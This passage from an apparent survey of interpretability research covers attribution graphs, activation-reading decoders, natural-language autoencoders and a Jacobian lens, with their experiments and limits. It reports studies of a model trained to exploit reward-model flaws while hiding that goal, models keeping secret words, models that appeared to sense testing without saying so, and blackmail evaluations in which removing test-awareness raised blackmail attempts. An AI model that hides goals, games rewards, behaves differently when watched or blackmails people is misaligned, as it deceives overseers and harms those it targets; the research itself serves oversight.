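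These questions were a favourable test because the intermediate step was known in advance. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the known structure. Patel and colleagues also tried an open-ended search, in which they made graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, had another language model pick the ten most interesting, and found two worth reporting. In one, river features were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water. The model then named a river, so this may be planning, but the river features could also just make "Fork" a likely next word.

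*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by fixed rules, so a researcher can see why each feature is in its group. It then compares interventions on each group with interventions on matched random features. This control is useful because a large enough disturbance might change the model's answer no matter which features were chosen.

Other researchers have extended the method beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that also reads images, though people still work out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to image generators and compares it with the simpler method of choosing features that are active together. Features chosen from the graph succeeded more often at changing a colour that the generator uses by default and damaged the object less, though on one generator they still destroyed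 a third of the objects.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to feature dictionaries. Arora and colleagues returned to ordinary neurons, but measured them before the layer mixes their signals, whereas earlier comparisons had used the mixed output. They mainly tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, another open model, prefers "are" to "is" after "the parents". When they kept about 200 neurons and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages, the model's preference for the right verb was almost as strong as before. Removing those 200 neurons instead almost eliminated the preference. Circuits made of neurons were about as small as those made of dictionary features, and needed no second network or error terms. Arora and colleagues also found neurons for the intermediate steps in questions about state capitals.

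This weakens the case that finding a small circuit requires a dictionary, but it doesn't show that the neurons are as easy to label as dictionary features. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoder features considerably more interpretable than neurons in their own models, and both results could be right.

Dictionaries also often do worse than supervised methods on practical tasks, as Arora and colleagues note, citing two studies from 2025. A supervised method learns from labelled examples of the concept it has to detect, as the ordinary classifier did when it beat the prophage feature in the DNA model. Such comparisons are fair if the goal is to detect a known concept, but they are less informative about whether dictionaries can find one that nobody thought to label.

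### How complete an explanation needs to be

Researchers disagree about whether to try to explain a model completely. Some want to reverse-engineer the whole computation, as Nanda's group nearly did for modular addition. Others accept a partial explanation if it helps with a specific task and does better than simpler methods.

The best argument for the more ambitious aim is that researchers may not know what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues set out to show that Haiku writes rhymes without planning ahead. They gave it a line ending in "grab it" and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before it had written the next line. When they suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they inserted features for a chosen word at the line break, and the next line ended with that word 70% of the time. They accept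 that researchers could have used simpler tools to test for planning once they suspected it, but expect that thinking of the right hypothesis will often be the hardest part.

The complexity of attribution graphs suggests that a complete account of a model's computation may be neither feasible nor readable. Lindsey and colleagues say that apparently only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully, and someone would then have to extract the key ideas from that graph. But partial accounts can already be used. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses the structure of attribution graphs to predict which steps in a model's written reasoning are wrong, and these predictions can be scored without understanding each graph.

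Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to keep this goal secret. Lindsey and colleagues found features that represented these flaws. When they suppressed these features, the probability that the model would start adding an unrequested verse to a poem fell from about 48% to 12%, so a partial explanation was enough to change the behaviour. But when the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, most of the influence on that answer came through other routes.

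The two sides are partly seeking different kinds of conclusion. Researchers can show that Haiku uses Texas on the way to Austin by finding that step and changing it, even if much of the graph remains unexplained. But to show that a model has no hidden goal, they would have to explain the rest of the graph too. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that finding nothing suspicious with their present method would be only modest evidence that a model is safe, because the method could easily miss a problem.

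## Asking questions of a language model's internal states

An attribution graph can take hours to read and covers only one prompt. A more direct approach is to train a second language model, a decoder, that takes the studied model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. A researcher could then ask what goal the studied model is pursuing or which word it is avoiding. But a language model can produce a plausible answer to almost any question, so the main problem is finding out whether the decoder's answer came from the activations.

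### Training a decoder on known answers

In 2024, Pan and colleagues named this task LatentQA and trained a decoder for it. An existing language model wrote their training examples, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Each example contains a prompt, a question and an answer. The prompt gives the studied model a known property, for instance by instructing it to write formally. The question and answer are about that property, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" and "Formal and professional". The researchers run the studied model on the prompt, record its activations, and train the decoder to give the right answer from the activations and the question. Because they know the instruction, they know the right answer without having to interpret the activations by hand.

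Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used more varied training in *Activation Oracles*. Their decoder, or oracle, starts as a copy of the studied model. Besides Pan's questions, it learns to answer yes-or-no questions about texts and to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded ones. Any text can supply examples for the prediction task. The full training set has about a million examples.

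One of their tests uses a model that someone has trained to play Taboo. It gives hints about a secret word, such as "tree", but never says it. The oracle finds the word as follows:

1. Run the Taboo model on a prompt that does not mention the secret, and record its activations.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle with a placeholder for each recorded activation, followed by a question about the secret word.
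3. While the oracle processes this prompt, add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle continue as usual and write its answer, "tree".

In step 3, the oracle's activation h becomes

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where v is the recorded activation and ‖·‖ means length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (20, 0). The method shortens v to (5, 0) and adds it, which gives (8, 4). This rescaling lets the oracle accept activations of very different sizes.

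### Hidden words and hidden training

Karvonen and colleagues tested 20 Taboo models, each with its own word. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, the studied model followed a coded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The earlier methods used hand-tuned procedures of up to four steps, while the oracle needed only one question. However, on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the best method that did not look inside the model outperformed the oracle. That method had the model continue a user's message from an opening such as "The secret is".

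The researchers also trained six models to give one kind of bad advice, such as risky investment advice. They gave the oracle the difference between each model's activations before and after this training, and passed its answer to an auditing program. The program could usually identify the subject of the training, about as well as it could with a specialised method that needed tuning for each task. It rarely detected broader problems, but most of the models behaved normally on other subjects, so there may have been little to detect.

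A success rate of 21% is impressive for a word that appears nowhere in the prompt, but about four in five answers were still wrong. The oracle never learned to express uncertainty, so it often guesses, and someone who doesn't know the secret can't tell a guess from a correct reading. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies faults in the conversational training data and the token-prediction task. It proposes recording activations from several layers, training on text the studied model wrote, and inserting the activations more strongly, but predicts that improving the token-prediction task will help most.

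### Does the answer come from the activations?

A decoder can answer a question correctly without revealing anything about the model being studied. Given activations from a prompt about the currency of the United States, the decoder might recover the words of the prompt and answer "dollar" from what it learned in its own training. The researcher already had the prompt, so the activations would have added no information.

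In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) showed that earlier tests could not rule this out. They used six sets of questions from those tests, on subjects such as currencies and athletes' sports. With Llama 3.1 8B, a decoder trained on Pan's data averaged 64%, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama that received only the text of the prompt. With Ministral, the decoder scored 61% and the copy with only the text scored 68%. They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations. Answering from this reconstruction worked about as well as the decoder on most of the question sets.

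A better test needs facts that the decoder cannot guess. Li and colleagues invented people, taught only the studied model facts about them, and asked the decoder about those facts. When the facts fitted the names, so that a person's name suggested their country, the decoder got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3%, and the decoder's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the studied model had learned. When the researchers also invented the countries, foods and other attributes, the decoder scored 0% on every kind of question.

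They also reversed the test by training only the decoder on the made-up facts. Its average score across six kinds of question was 27%, about the same as the 24% it scored when both models had been trained on such facts. A decoder that used only the activations should have done no better than chance, because the studied model had not been trained on the facts. The result is strong evidence that the decoder was answering from what it had learned in its own training.

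Decoders may read activations despite these low scores, because the activations may have contained little of this information. A simple classifier trained directly on them averaged only 25%. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the test with shuffled facts and got better results. Their oracles for open models scored about 14%, compared with 5% for an untrained decoder, and an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 35%. These oracles had never learned the facts, so the improvement must have come at least partly from the activations. The Taboo result is similar evidence, since neither the prompt nor the oracle's training reveals the secret word.

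Another possible control is to ask the same question but replace the activations with ones from an unrelated prompt. If the answer stays the same, it did not depend on the activations, which suggests that the decoder is guessing from the question. A decoder that only recovers the prompt from the activations would still pass this test, because its answer would change with the prompt. Detecting that kind of decoder requires asking about facts that are missing from the prompt.

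Published decoders can be hard to check, too. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) records a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and model. It gives no score for LatentQA, because a faulty reproduction would have made the paper's own method look better by comparison.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Question-answering decoders learn only from cases where someone knows the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) avoids this requirement by using two models. The verbalizer describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring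 it closer.

The reconstruction score is

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the score is 0.7. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A score of 0.7 on new activations guarantees that the descriptions contain enough information for this reconstructor to recover 70% of the variation, but a person may not be able to find that information in the words, because the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs, the score rose while the text turned into gibberish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its earlier style. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered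 the score only slightly, which is good evidence against a private code.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that each claim is true. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training even as the score improved.

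These checks cover only claims about the text, and claims about what the model is thinking are harder to judge. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The description is probably wrong, but we cannot rule out that the model's computation involves dogs in some way.

Researchers can test such claims by editing a description and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the rhyme about a rabbit, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and rebuilt an activation from each version. They then added the difference between the two activations to the model's real activation at the line break. About half the time, the model ended the next line with "mouse" or "house". But the edited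 description contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made that word more likely.

Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change to its activations had less effect. The edit changed only what the descriptions said about the reward, so this is better evidence that they captured something the model used to choose. The original behaviour is fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

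Descriptions can also suggest a hypothesis that nobody had thought to test. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated response, and they later found such examples.

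The evidence from a test with a hidden goal is more ambiguous. Auditing programs investigated the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models. Programs that could use the verbalizer's descriptions identified this goal without access to the training data. Programs using sparse autoencoders could not do so reliably. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so it could have supplied what that model had learned about the flaws from its own weights, as Li's decoder did with the invented people. The descriptions would still help an auditor find out what the model had learned, but they would not show that the model was using that knowledge in a particular response.

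### Which concepts a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic released in July, reads activations without training a decoder. It calculates how a small change to an activation affects the model's final layer, both at the same token and at later ones, and averages the result over 1,000 prompts. For each layer, this gives a matrix J, the Jacobian lens. Applied to an activation h, the lens gives every token a score,

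softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where norm rescales the result, W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activations into word scores, and softmax converts those scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are the ones that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging is important because a "spider" representation may lead to the answer "8" in one prompt, but over many prompts it should make "spider" more likely.

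Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed to "6". Similar replacements changed the answer as predicted for 70% of 50 such questions.

The researchers then tested how much of a concept's representation matters for putting it into words. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each concept's representation into a part made from a few of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but replacing just that part moved a new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder did so in 5%.

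This shows another weakness of the reconstruction score. A description could account for 70% of the variation in an activation and still omit the small part that the model uses to name a concept.

The model also uses information that does not pass through these word directions. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its "Spanish" direction with "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. It must therefore have represented the language in another way for these tasks.

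Sometimes a concept appears in the lens only when a question requires it. When the model continued a text with lines of regular length, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear there, and replacing them changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement did not affect where the model broke its lines.

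A model can therefore use information that it cannot report at that moment, though it may still be possible to put that information into words. The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. The lens also does not show how concepts relate to one another. A trained decoder might find information elsewhere in the activations. If a goal does not appear in the lens, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks the goal, especially if the behaviour has become automatic.

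The study's title refers to a theory of human consciousness in which a limited "workspace" makes information available for speech and reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Their questions influenced the study before its release. This was a form of outside scrutiny, but not an independent replication. Gurnee and his co-authors take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

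### Asking the model itself

The simplest way to find out what information a model has is to ask it. This can work much better than a decoder when there is no reason to expect the model to conceal the answer. In the test with shuffled facts by Karvonen and colleagues, the studied models answered over 80% of direct, open-ended questions correctly, while the oracles for those models scored about 14%. The comparison favours the models, because they processed the question before answering, whereas the oracles used activations from a prompt that contained only a name. The models' accuracy also depended on the wording, and fell to little better than chance when the researchers turned the questions into yes-or-no ones.

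Models describe their own reasoning less reliably than they recall facts, as Haiku's false description of how it adds numbers showed. But some of their reports do depend on their internal states. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they inserted the direction for "lightning" while the model read the question, it reported lightning. The model named the inserted concept in 54% of trials. Disabling the 1% of attention heads that best carry such information between tokens reduced this to 9%, while disabling random heads did not reduce it.

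The same experiment shows how a report can be partly right. The researchers inserted no concept, but they began the model's answer for it with a claim to have detected a thought. The model went on to give "elephant" as the thought. The lens had shown "elephant" while the model was reading the question, so the model had named a concept that was in its activations but that nobody had implanted.

Reports of experience are even harder to interpret. When the researchers suppressed the strongest word directions in some of the middle layers, models described their own processing in flatter, more mechanical language. They described an imagined person's feelings that way too, so the change is not specific to how models describe themselves.

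Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that their descriptions are preferable to a follow-up question, because the model may answer dishonestly or the question may lead it to a conclusion it had not already reached. The experiment with line lengths supports the second concern, because asking for the length put that information into a form the model could report. Questions put to a decoder can also suggest an answer. When the researchers turned their verbalizers into question-answering decoders, rewording a question changed scores by up to 10 percentage points.

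A model's output may also omit something that affects its behaviour. The researchers searched the descriptions for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 evaluations the model's output never mentioned a test. Only two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts showed such signs, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic generally made the signs less common. Nobody knows what the model believed, so these percentages are useful for comparing tests but do not measure how confident it was. In one test, which gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the suspicion appeared more often in the model's responses than in the descriptions, probably because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

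Gurnee and colleagues used a similar blackmail test to find out whether such a suspicion affects what a model does. They removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from Sonnet 4.5. The share of responses in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and the number of blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 trials. The suspicion was therefore one reason the model behaved well, but not the only one, because it still did not attempt blackmail in the other 167.
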